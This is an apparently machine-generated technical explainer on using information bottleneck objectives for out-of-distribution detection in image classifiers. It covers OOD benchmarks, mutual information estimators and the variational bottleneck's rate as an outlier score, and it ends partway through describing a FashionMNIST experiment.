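# Information bottleneck objectives for out-of-distribution detection

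## Outlier detection, mutual information and the information bottleneck

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, at test time, inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. In image classification, these are typically pictures of something outside the training classes. For example, a network trained to label pictures as either cats or dogs will give one of those labels to a photograph of an airplane. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID) data, and inputs like the airplane are called outliers.

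The information bottleneck is a criterion from information theory for summarising data. Under this criterion, a good summary carries much information about a chosen target and little about anything else in the input. In a classifier, the input is X, the target is the class label Y, and the summary is the feature Z, the internal representation from which the network computes its answer. Researchers have added bottleneck terms to classifiers for several purposes, including outlier detection. Compressing the features of each class into a small region leaves most of the feature space empty, and an outlier may land in the empty part. But compression also deletes information, which may be what distinguished the outlier from the known classes.

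### Confidence on inputs from no known class

A classifier with K classes computes K numbers for each input, called logits, f₁, …, f_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by giving class k exp(f_k) divided by the sum of exp(f_j) over all K classes. These probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, leaving none for "none of these", and they depend only on the differences between logits. A large gap between the largest logit and the rest gives a confidence near 1, whatever caused the gap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a cat-dog classifier. An airplane looks like neither animal, but if it has some property the network uses to separate cats from dogs, the network may label it as one of them with high confidence.

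Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such inputs exist for ReLU networks, a large family whose units output max(0, t). A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the logits are an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. The gaps between logits then grow in proportion to α, and the confidence in the class with the steepest slope tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no region's matrix V has two identical rows, which is a very weak condition.

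Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled up without limit and the theorem does not directly cover image classifiers. Hein and colleagues therefore tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They scaled up images of uniform random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence; the median factor was 8.1. When they projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the network's confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of them. On natural images, the same network's average confidence was 0.949 for CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 for photographs of house numbers and 0.764 for CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred other classes. Confidence is too high on these natural outliers, but it is lower than on ID data, and a detector can use that difference.

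A change to the output layer can prevent arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds one specially constructed class and proves that, in a ReLU network, this class comes to dominate the original ones as an input moves away from the data. This result has little bearing on outliers that resemble the training images, which cause most of the difficulty.

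### Scores, thresholds and benchmarks

A detector adds to a classifier an outlier score S(x), which should be high for outliers, and a threshold λ. It flags the input x if S(x) is at least λ and otherwise keeps the classifier's label. Future outliers are unknown, so a practitioner would normally set λ from in-distribution (ID) data alone, for instance so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

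FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn outlier gets a more outlier-like score than a randomly drawn ID input, with ties counted as half. Chance gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that ID inputs tend to get more outlier-like scores than outliers do.

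"FPR at 95%" has two meanings. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, count ID inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, count outliers as positive, so their figure is the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. The two numbers are not comparable, but AUROC is the same under either convention.

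OpenOOD is a public benchmark that fixes datasets, training recipes and metrics so that detectors from different papers can be compared fairly. Its first release, *OpenOOD* (2022), separated near outliers, which differ from the ID data only in meaning, from far outliers, which also differ visibly in style. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the near group in version 1.5 consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which both contain photographs of objects. The far group consists of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes (Places365). ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that meaning gives no clear line between near and far outliers, so Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the outlier sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors.

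Benchmark construction can greatly affect measured detection performance. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR classes. They also excluded some popular outlier sets whose images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial, and they tuned each detector on validation outliers from classes absent from the test set. Earlier papers had often tuned on the test outliers themselves. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a near-outlier benchmark whose "outliers" included a class from the training set. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 0.326, far worse than chance, to 0.911.

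### Two baseline scores

The oldest standard baseline uses the classifier's confidence to detect outliers. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) use the negative of the largest softmax probability as the outlier score. They warn that this probability is a misleading measure of confidence in isolation, but detection depends only on how the score orders inputs.

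Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score as a replacement. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)),

and higher energy marks a likelier outlier. The two scores are close relatives: the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals E(x) plus the largest logit. Adding the largest logit cancels the overall level of the logits, while the energy retains it. Liu and colleagues give a pair of images for which this matters. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.0 and a house number 0.99, which is hardly a difference. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

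Over six outlier sets, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and on two of the six sets it fell. So a large gain at one threshold can go with almost no change in the overall ranking. One of the six was also a resized dataset of the kind that OpenOOD later excluded for its artefacts. The results of Zhang and colleagues, in AUROC (%), are less flattering:

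| ID data | Near: softmax | Near: energy | Far: softmax | Far: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 87.58 | 90.73 | 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 80.91 | 77.76 | 79.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 82.50 | 90.13 | 90.86 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 75.89 | 85.23 | 89.47 |

Energy performs better on far outliers in all four rows, but worse on near outliers in three of them. On CIFAR-10, both differences are similar to or smaller than the variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the roughly 40 methods in the benchmark was best everywhere.

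There is also a theoretical reason for caution. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does not determine the energy of an input, although Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers it for ID inputs. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same constant to all the logits of an input leaves these probabilities unchanged but shifts the energy by that constant. The energy level therefore depends on the optimisation and the architecture. The bottleneck objective, discussed below, has a similar gap.

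Softmax confidence and energy are post-hoc methods, which work on a trained network without retraining it. Bottleneck methods mostly change how the network learns its features during training.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a discrete variable, H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), measures how uncertain its value is. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. Four equally likely inputs have an entropy of 2 bits, and two equally likely classes have 1 bit.

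The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions p and q over the same values is D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from p with a code built for q. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and D(p‖q) generally differs from D(q‖p).

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A|B) is the entropy that remains in A on average once B is known. It is also a KL divergence, the one between the joint distribution p(a,b) and the product p(a)p(b) that would hold if the two were independent. For an input and its feature there is a third form, useful later:

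I(X;Z) = Σ_x p(x) D( p(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

Each input contributes to the mutual information between inputs and features. Its contribution is the divergence between its own feature distribution and the average feature distribution over all inputs, weighted by the input's probability.

### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, start from a problem in data compression. Classical theory tells an engineer how far a signal can shrink for a given amount of distortion, but the engineer has to supply the measure of distortion, and often nobody knows the right one. Speech is their example. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet for someone interested only in the words it loses nothing. Their solution is to name a second variable Y, here the words, and let it determine what counts as relevant. One then looks for a possibly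 random rule p(z|x) that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term measures compression and the second measures relevance, and β sets the weight of relevance relative to compression. At β = 0 the best code maps every input to a single point, and as β grows without limit the best code becomes arbitrarily detailed.

A feature depends on the input and perhaps on some added noise, but the network does not see the label when it computes the feature. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) writes this condition as p(x,y,z) = p(x) p(y|x) p(z|x). Given the input, the label has no further bearing on the feature, so I(Z;Y|X) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information splits what Z carries about the pair (X,Y) in two ways:

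I(Z;X,Y) = I(X;Z) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

Since I(Z;Y|X) is zero, it follows that

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

Everything the feature retains about the input is either information about its class or within-class information, the details that remain once the class is known. Substituting this into the objective gives

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z|Y) − (β − 1) I(Z;Y).

Each bit of within-class information adds 1 to the loss at any β, while each bit of class information lowers the loss by β − 1 if β is above 1. So β only sets the relative weight of the two kinds of information, which matters only if a code ever has to give up one to get the other.

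### Four inputs in two classes

Take four equally likely inputs: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Colour determines the class, so the two red shapes form class A and the two blue ones class B. Four deterministic codes suggest themselves. The identity code gives each input its own feature. The class code records the colour, the shape code records the shape, and the constant code gives all four inputs the same feature. Their costs in bits are:

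| Code | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | I(X;Z\|Y) | Cost | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 − β | 1.5 | 0 | −8 |
| Class | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − β | 0.5 | −1 | −9 |
| Shape | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The identity code's loss is always exactly one bit higher than the class code's, because the identity code also stores the shape, which adds no information about the class. The class code has a lower loss than the constant code when β exceeds 1 and a higher loss when β is below 1. Raising β from 2 to 10 changes the losses, but the class code still has the lowest.

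Intermediate codes do no better. Suppose the encoder outputs the colour with probability q and a blank symbol otherwise. Both mutual informations then equal q bits, so the objective is q(1 − β). This is smallest at q = 0 when β < 1 and at q = 1 when β > 1, and it is the same for every q when β = 1.

*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that this is general. If each input has one definite label, a code that copies the label has all the class information, H(Y), and no within-class information. Neither goal has to be traded for the other, so every β above 1 has the same optimum. Ambiguous labels would change this, because a code might then have to retain more detail about the input to predict slightly better, but most classification datasets give each image a single label. The paper also shows that when labels are nearly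 deterministic, the solutions for different values of β lie close to a single point.

Kolchinsky and colleagues trained a network with a noisy two-dimensional feature on MNIST digits. They added the noise because a continuous feature computed without it can carry infinite information about a continuous input. Their coefficient multiplies the compression term, so it equals 1/β in the notation of Tishby and colleagues. Varying it produced only three kinds of solution. With no compression term, the feature held about 8 nats of information about the input, although the label has only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. As soon as the term had any weight, the features contracted to ten compact clusters, one for each digit, and lost the surplus information. At a coefficient of about 0.45, they collapsed to a single cluster. In theory the collapse happens at β = 1, but here it happened at about β = 2.2, a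 difference Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute to practical details of the optimisation.

Squaring the compression term allowed intermediate amounts of compression. The network then merged classes step by step, into six clusters and then three, but the groups had no evident meaning. In one run, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs grouped the digits differently.

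β can still be useful in practice, because networks do not reach the ideal optimum and, for images, their designers must replace the mutual informations with bounds or estimates. But when each image has one label, changing β does not move the ideal solution. If outlier detection improves steadily as β changes in such an experiment, the improvement probably comes from the approximation, the noise model or the training procedure.

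### A fifth input

An input that never occurs in training has probability zero. I(X;Z), the average feature distribution p(z) and I(Z;Y) all weight each input by its probability, so this input affects none of them. The encoder can map it to the feature of class A, the feature of class B or somewhere else, and the objective value of the class code is still 1 − β.

Detection depends on this choice. Let the outlier score be the distance from a feature to the nearest class feature. Under the class code, all four known inputs score zero. If the fifth input maps to the feature of class A, it also scores zero, and the AUROC is 50%. If it maps anywhere away from both classes, the AUROC is 100%, even though the objective has the same value in both cases.

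A real network applies the same weights to every image, so it also assigns a representation to the fifth input, and that representation depends on the properties to which the weights respond. If the new input is a red triangle, a network that has compressed its features down to colour will treat it as a member of class A, because the network has discarded the shape that would have identified the input as OOD. If the new input is a green square, its colour identifies it as OOD, and a network that also encodes shape has extra variation among its ID features that doesn't help detection.

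Li and colleagues found both situations in ordinary classifiers, without any bottleneck term. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then presented dogs as outliers. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a score based on distance in feature space reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The three-class task had not required the network to learn to tell dogs from cats. In networks trained on ImageNet, they then discarded some feature directions, using the actual outliers to choose which to keep. This raised the AUROC of the same kind of distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions varied between outlier sets, and a selection that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

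Discarding information can thus help a detector a good deal, but only if it is the right information, and which information is right depends on outliers the designer has not seen. A bottleneck objective with the class label as its target selects what to discard by its relevance to the known classes, and its value does not depend on where the encoder maps unseen inputs. One later proposal changes the target so that it distinguishes ID data from outliers, but the designer then has to assume how outliers are distributed. Any method that uses a bottleneck for outlier detection therefore needs something besides the objective to keep the features of unseen inputs away from those of the known classes.

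## How mutual information is estimated during training

With only four inputs, both terms of the bottleneck objective are short sums. For an image classifier, they depend on two distributions that nobody can write down, the average feature distribution p(z) and the true class probabilities given a feature, p(y|z):

p(z) = ∫ p(x) p(z|x) dx,

p(y|z) = (1/p(z)) ∫ p(x) p(y|x) p(z|x) dx.

Both integrals run over every image the data distribution could produce, but a training set is only a finite sample of those images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) note in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* that the computation is feasible when all variables are discrete or all are jointly Gaussian. Photographs and their features fit neither case, so researchers train on substitutes for the two terms. A substitute can penalise arrangements of features that the original objective treats as equally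 good, which matters for outlier detection.

### Infinite information in deterministic features

The compression term has a more basic problem in an ordinary deterministic network, where I(X;Z) can be infinite. Let X be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let Z = X. Rounding Z to one of m equal intervals leaves ln m nats of information about X, which grows without limit as m increases, so I(X;Z) is infinite. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) gives the general reason, which is that a deterministic feature has no spread once x is known, so its conditional differential entropy is minus infinity. According to the review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), I(X;Z) is infinite for continuous inputs and many common activation functions, including tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU.

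Digital images take finitely many values, so their information is finite. However, *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that for discrete inputs and strictly monotone activations, I(X;Z) equals the input entropy H(X) whatever the weights are. For 50,000 distinct, equally likely training images, it is ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, both before and after training. Because I(X;Z) is constant, its gradient is zero, and adding it to the loss has no effect on training.

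Several earlier studies reported that mutual information falls during training. They estimated it by sorting each unit's output into bins and computing the entropy of the binned values. This entropy depends on the bin width and, as *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes, can't exceed d ln m for d units with m bins each. If the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters of features, most features fall into one bin and the estimate drops to nearly zero. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that such estimates often describe the geometry of the features. Mutual information can be computed exactly in networks whose units have only a few output levels.

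The usual remedy is added noise, as in Kolchinsky and colleagues' network: Z = f(X) + ε. If f(X) is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

I(X;Z) = ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²).

This gives 0.35 nats when s = σ and 2.31 nats when s = 10σ. Only the ratio s/σ matters, so a network can compress by shrinking its features or by increasing the noise. If the noise is fixed, the network can avoid compression by scaling up its features. Invertible networks, which lose no information by construction, need added noise for the same reason.

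### Two bounds for a noisy classifier

Training minimises I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), so a safe substitute is an upper bound on this quantity. This bound requires an upper bound on the compression term, I(X;Z), and a lower bound on the relevance term, I(Z;Y). Alemi and colleagues derive both from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

For the relevance term, let q(y|z) be the probability that the classifier's output layer assigns to class y. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log q(y|z), and it splits into two parts:

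E[−log q(y|z)] = H(Y|Z) + E_z[ D(p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)) ].

The second part is at least zero. Since I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), it follows that

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is 2.30 nats, so an expected cross-entropy of 0.20 nats guarantees that the feature contains at least 2.10 nats of information about the class. H(Y) does not depend on the network, so lowering the cross-entropy raises this lower bound. Ordinary classifier training therefore already includes the relevance term, and a bottleneck classifier adds only the compression term and the noise it requires. To attribute a gain in outlier detection to compression, an experiment should compare the bottleneck classifier with the same noisy network trained without the compression term.

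For the compression term, Alemi and colleagues replace the unknown p(z) with a reference distribution r(z) of their choosing. The log ratio of p(z|x) to r(z) is the log ratio of p(z|x) to p(z) plus the log ratio of p(z) to r(z). Averaging over inputs and features gives

E_x[ D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) ] = I(X;Z) + D(p(z) ‖ r(z)).

The left side is the average rate. It is an upper bound on I(X;Z), and the gap equals the divergence between the average feature distribution and the reference distribution.

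In their implementation, the encoder computes a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i for each coordinate of the feature, and r is a standard Gaussian centred at the origin. The rate of one input is then

½ Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − ln σ_i²).

The network samples each feature as z_i = μ_i + σ_i ε_i, where ε_i is standard Gaussian noise. The noise does not depend on the weights, so gradients pass through μ and σ as in ordinary backpropagation. The rate of a single input can also serve as an outlier score, as described in the next section.

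The excess in this bound can penalize the distance between classes even when that distance adds no information. Suppose there are two equally likely classes and a one-dimensional feature with σ = 0.2, and the encoder gives every input of one class the mean +m and every input of the other the mean −m. At m = 1 the two clusters hardly overlap, so the feature holds ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information, all of it about the class. The average rate is 1.63 nats. At m = 3 the feature still holds 0.69 nats, but the rate is 5.63. The bottleneck objective has the same value in both cases, while the bound on the information is 4 nats higher at m = 3. Training with this bound tends to keep the classes near the origin and only as far apart as the cross-entropy requires. If r instead had one component at each cluster, it could match p(z) and the excess would vanish.

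The choice of reference distribution affects how much empty space lies between classes, which is not the same as how much information the feature loses. A distance-based outlier detector may respond to either.

### Estimates from matched and shuffled pairs

Other methods estimate mutual information directly from samples. They train a second network, the critic, to assign a number T(x,z) to each pair of an input x and a feature z. The critic is trained to give high values when z comes from x and low values when z comes from another input. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025), which applies a bottleneck to robot learning, obtains the mismatched pairs by shuffling the batch.

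InfoNCE treats this as a multiple-choice problem. For each input in a batch of K, the critic has to pick out the right feature among all K:

I(X;Z) ≥ ln K + E[ (1/K) Σ_i ln ( exp T(x_i,z_i) / Σ_j exp T(x_i,z_j) ) ].

The fraction is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive and the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With a batch size K of 256, the limit is 5.55 nats, even if the true mutual information is higher.

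Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, has no such ceiling. It maximises the right side of

I(X;Z) ≥ E_matched[T] − ln E_shuffled[exp T].

The exponential in the second term makes this estimate unstable. Choi and Lee (2020), in *Regularized Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, tested it on a variable that takes 16 equally likely values, paired with itself, so the true mutual information is ln 16 = 2.77 nats. With batches of 100, the estimate converged, but its two terms kept drifting together, because adding a constant to T raises both by the same amount. With batches of 10, the estimate failed. On average, one shuffled pair in 16 matches by chance, and that pair dominates the average of exp T. When a batch contains no chance match, the critic's output for matching pairs can grow almost unchecked. When a match appears, the second term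 jumps.

Their correction, ReMINE, subtracts λ(ln E_shuffled[exp T] − C)² from the objective. This fixes the free constant and limits how far the outputs can run away. They compared estimators on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which the true mutual information has an exact formula, using batches of 64. Adding the reported biases to the true values gives these average estimates in nats:

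| True value | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 1.70 | 3.00 | 3.69 | 4.00 | 4.11 |
| MINE | 1.85 | 3.76 | 6.32 | 41.81 | error above 100 |
| ReMINE | 1.84 | 3.73 | 5.51 | 7.38 | 9.49 |
| Nearest neighbours (Mixed KSG) | 0.51 | 1.01 | 1.49 | 1.92 | 2.36 |

InfoNCE estimates level off just below their ceiling of ln 64 = 4.16 nats. MINE is accurate when the true mutual information is up to 4 nats, but useless from 8 nats upward. The nearest-neighbour method, which uses no critic, gives an estimate of only about a quarter of the true value.

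InfoNCE and MINE are both lower bounds on mutual information, so they suit the relevance term, which is maximized. Using them for the compression term is risky because the encoder is trained to lower the estimate while the critic is trained to raise it. The encoder can lower the estimate by making the dependence harder for the critic to detect, without reducing the actual mutual information.

*CLUB* (2020) proposes an upper bound from the same kinds of pairs:

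I(X;Z) ≤ E_matched[log p(z|x)] − E_shuffled[log p(z|x)].

CLUB is guaranteed to be an upper bound when p(z|x) is known, as it is for an encoder with Gaussian noise. The guarantee fails if a poor approximation replaces p(z|x). For example, an approximation that ignores x makes the two averages equal, so the estimate is zero regardless of the true mutual information. Even with the exact p(z|x), the bound can be very loose. In the two-cluster example, it equals m²/σ², which is 25 nats at m = 1 and 225 nats at m = 3, although the feature holds only 0.69 nats. As a compression term, CLUB would therefore pull the clusters together much more strongly than the average rate does.

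Kernel measures of dependence avoid estimating mutual information. For a batch of n inputs, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses fixed kernel functions to compute one table of similarities between every pair of inputs and another between every pair of features. It centres both tables so that rows and columns average zero, multiplies them entry by entry, sums the products and divides by (n − 1)². The result is large when similar inputs have similar features. HSIC needs no critic, but its value is not in nats and changes with the kernel's width, and minimising it does not minimise a bound on I(X;Z). In *The HSIC Bottleneck*, Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (2019) trained networks with such a measure in place of cross-entropy and backpropagation, and reported classification performance comparable to standard training on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

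### How much a sample can certify

Better critics cannot remove all of these difficulties. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) study procedures that compute a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, where the bound must be valid with probability at least 0.99 for every possible distribution. They prove that when N is at least 50, the bound from any such procedure is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96. This limit is about 26.6 nats for 50,000 samples and about 16.1 nats for a batch of 256.

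The proof is easiest to follow for a KL divergence D(p‖q) estimated from N samples of q. If we replace q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise, the divergence from p to this mixture is at most ln N, however large D(p‖q) was. Yet there is at least a one-in-four chance that none of the N samples comes from p, and the data then look exactly like data from q. A bound that must also hold for the mixture therefore can't safely exceed ln N. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the theorem that MINE estimates are accurate with a moderate number of samples. The required number actually grows exponentially with the range of the critic's output.

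The limit is a problem for the compression term, which can be large, but not for the much smaller relevance term, which cannot exceed the entropy of the label (6.9 nats even for ImageNet's thousand classes). It also applies only to lower bounds. McAllester and Stratos show that cross-entropy can still give meaningful upper bounds on large entropies, and the average rate is an upper bound on mutual information.

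Estimates can fall far short of the true value even when that value is well below this limit. Choi and Lee used MINE to estimate the mutual information between an ImageNet image and its label, and between an ImageNet image and another image of the same class. The true value in both cases is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats. After 20 epochs, the estimates were 6.1 nats for the first pair and 1.1 for the second. Choi and Lee stopped before convergence, so the second estimate might have risen, but a compression term has to act throughout training, including before its estimator converges.

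More recent evaluations have not found a generally reliable estimator. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested neural estimators on effectively unlimited synthetic data, so that a shortage of samples would not affect the results. With enough training, the estimators recovered the true value for low-dimensional Gaussian variables, but all of them underestimated it in a harder case. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared nearest-neighbour methods, critics such as MINE and InfoNCE, and an estimator based on diffusion models. Their tests include MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, paired so that the true value is known. Each class of method performed best in some settings. The remaining obstacles they list include sensitivity to small amounts of added noise, which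 is a difficulty for a bottleneck that depends on adding noise.

### A critic's output as an outlier score

A trained critic also scores each individual pair, and a later version of Choi and Lee's paper tests these scores on outliers. With the constant fixed, exp T estimates the ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)). For ten equally common classes, this ratio is 10 for an image with its correct label and 0 for an image with a wrong one. A ReMINE critic trained on CIFAR-10 gave values around 10 for training pairs and similar values, with some errors, for test pairs. When Choi and Lee fed it MNIST digits, it gave nearly all the pairs low ratios. They suggest the output may be useful for OOD detection.

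This evidence is thin. The appendix shows only histograms, with no AUROC or baseline, and MNIST images are very unlike CIFAR-10 images. The text describes training on images with labels, but the caption refers to pairs of images from the same class. If the text is right, low ratios may reflect mismatched labels rather than unfamiliar images, because the notation indicates that each digit was paired with its MNIST label. A network that confidently mistook every digit for some arbitrary CIFAR-10 class would match that label only about one time in ten, so it would also give low ratios to the other pairs. A deployed detector has no label and would have to use something like the largest ratio over the ten classes, which the appendix does not report. The experiment also has no compression term, so it tests the estimator but not the bottleneck.

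### What the coefficient weights

Alemi and colleagues, like Kolchinsky and colleagues, put their coefficient b on the compression term, so b = 0.001 corresponds to β = 1000. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) follows the same convention. Even after conversion, equal values of β need not mean equal compression.

On MNIST, the error rate of Alemi and colleagues' classifier with a 256-dimensional feature rose steeply once β fell below about 100 (b above about 0.01). With a two-dimensional feature, their classifier still predicted well at β = 10 (b = 0.1). Kolchinsky and colleagues' MNIST network, which used a different estimate of the compression term, collapsed only at about β = 2.2. A weight of β = 20 would therefore compress too much in the first network but not in the other two.

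The effect of a given compression coefficient also depends on whether the code sums or averages the rate over coordinates. With 256 coordinates, the same coefficient penalizes the rate 256 times as heavily when the code sums as when it averages.

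## Variational bottleneck classifiers and the coding cost of an input

The variational information bottleneck is a classifier trained with two of the bounds from the previous section, using cross-entropy for the relevance term and the average rate for the compression term. Alemi and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to reduce overfitting and make networks harder to fool with small malicious changes to an image. They mentioned inputs from unknown classes only as a topic for future work. In 2018, three of the four researchers used the rate of a single input as an outlier score. Later methods changed the reference distribution used to compute the rate, and later comparisons were less favourable to the original version.

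### One training step

As in the previous section, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, and the network samples a feature z from that Gaussian. For MNIST, Alemi and colleagues used an encoder with two layers of 1,024 units. A decoder, here a single linear layer followed by a softmax, turns z into class probabilities q(y|z). The loss for an image x with label y is

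−ln q(y|z) + R(x)/β,

where R(x) is the rate of the image against the reference distribution r. Backpropagation then adjusts the encoder and the decoder together. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) multiplies the whole loss by β, which leaves the minimum where it is.

Suppose the feature has one coordinate and r is a standard normal distribution. For one image, the encoder outputs a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the random draw gives z = 1.7. If the decoder assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy is 0.105 nats. The rate is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) = 2.32 nats. The loss is therefore 0.129 at β = 100 and 1.26 at β = 2.

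The two terms conflict. The rate is lowest when the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, but then the feature contains no information about the image. The cross-entropy is lower when the means differ between classes and the standard deviations are small enough for the decoder to tell the classes apart.

### The coefficient and its extremes

At β = 1000, an extra nat of rate improves the objective if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.001 nats, while at β = 2 it must lower it by more than half a nat. Theory does not give the best β for a real network, so Alemi and colleagues trained networks with values spanning many orders of magnitude and compared their errors. On MNIST, a network with β = 1000 misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for a deterministic network. They tested only on ID data, and the best β for classification may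 not be the best for detecting outliers.

As β grows without limit, the rate loses its influence on training. The encoder shrinks its standard deviations towards zero, and the network becomes almost deterministic and overfits. As β becomes small, the encoder maps nearly every image to the reference distribution, so the classes become indistinguishable. The rate is a poor outlier score at both extremes. When β is very large, training does not keep the rate low for ID inputs, and when β is so small that the network collapses, the rate is zero for every input.

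For classification, one of their experiments separates the effect of the rate term from that of the noise. They trained small bottleneck networks on ImageNet features from a large pretrained network. A deterministic version classified 78.75% of images correctly, and a noisy version without the rate term 78.87%. Adding the rate term at β = 100 raised accuracy to 80.12% and reduced the estimated information about each image from over 10,000 bits to about 45. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from the rate term rather than the noise, although the original pretrained network was still slightly more accurate at 80.4%. The detection experiments below lack such a control.

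### Rate as an outlier score

The rate is a KL divergence, so it is a coding cost, the average number of extra nats that a code built for r needs to describe the image's feature. Training lowers the average rate for ID inputs but does nothing to lower it for other inputs, so a high rate signals an outlier.

This reasoning does not guarantee that outliers have high rates. Suppose the encoder gives images of class A a mean of +2 and images of class B a mean of −2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table lists the rates, in nats, of several inputs, first against a standard normal reference and then against an equal mixture of two Gaussians that match the classes.

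| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard normal | Two-part mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image of class A | 2 | 0.5 | 2.32 | 0.69 |
| Outlier far from both classes | 6 | 0.5 | 18.32 | 32.69 |
| Outlier encoded like the standard normal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.08 |
| Outlier encoded like class A | 2 | 0.5 | 2.32 | 0.69 |

With the standard normal reference, the outlier at the origin has a lower rate than any ID image, so a detector would accept it first. If the encoder mapped all outliers there, the AUROC would be 0%. An image may land at the origin because it lacks the shapes the encoder responds to. The mixture has low density between the classes, so it gives this outlier a high rate. No choice of reference helps with an outlier that the encoder encodes exactly like a member of class A.

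### The first detection experiment

In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) trained a bottleneck network and a deterministic baseline on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. The bottleneck network had a three-dimensional feature with a full covariance matrix, and its reference distribution was a learned mixture of 200 Gaussians. The baseline had the same convolutional body but a 128-dimensional feature. The two networks classified almost equally well, with 92.8% accuracy for the bottleneck and 92.9% for the baseline.

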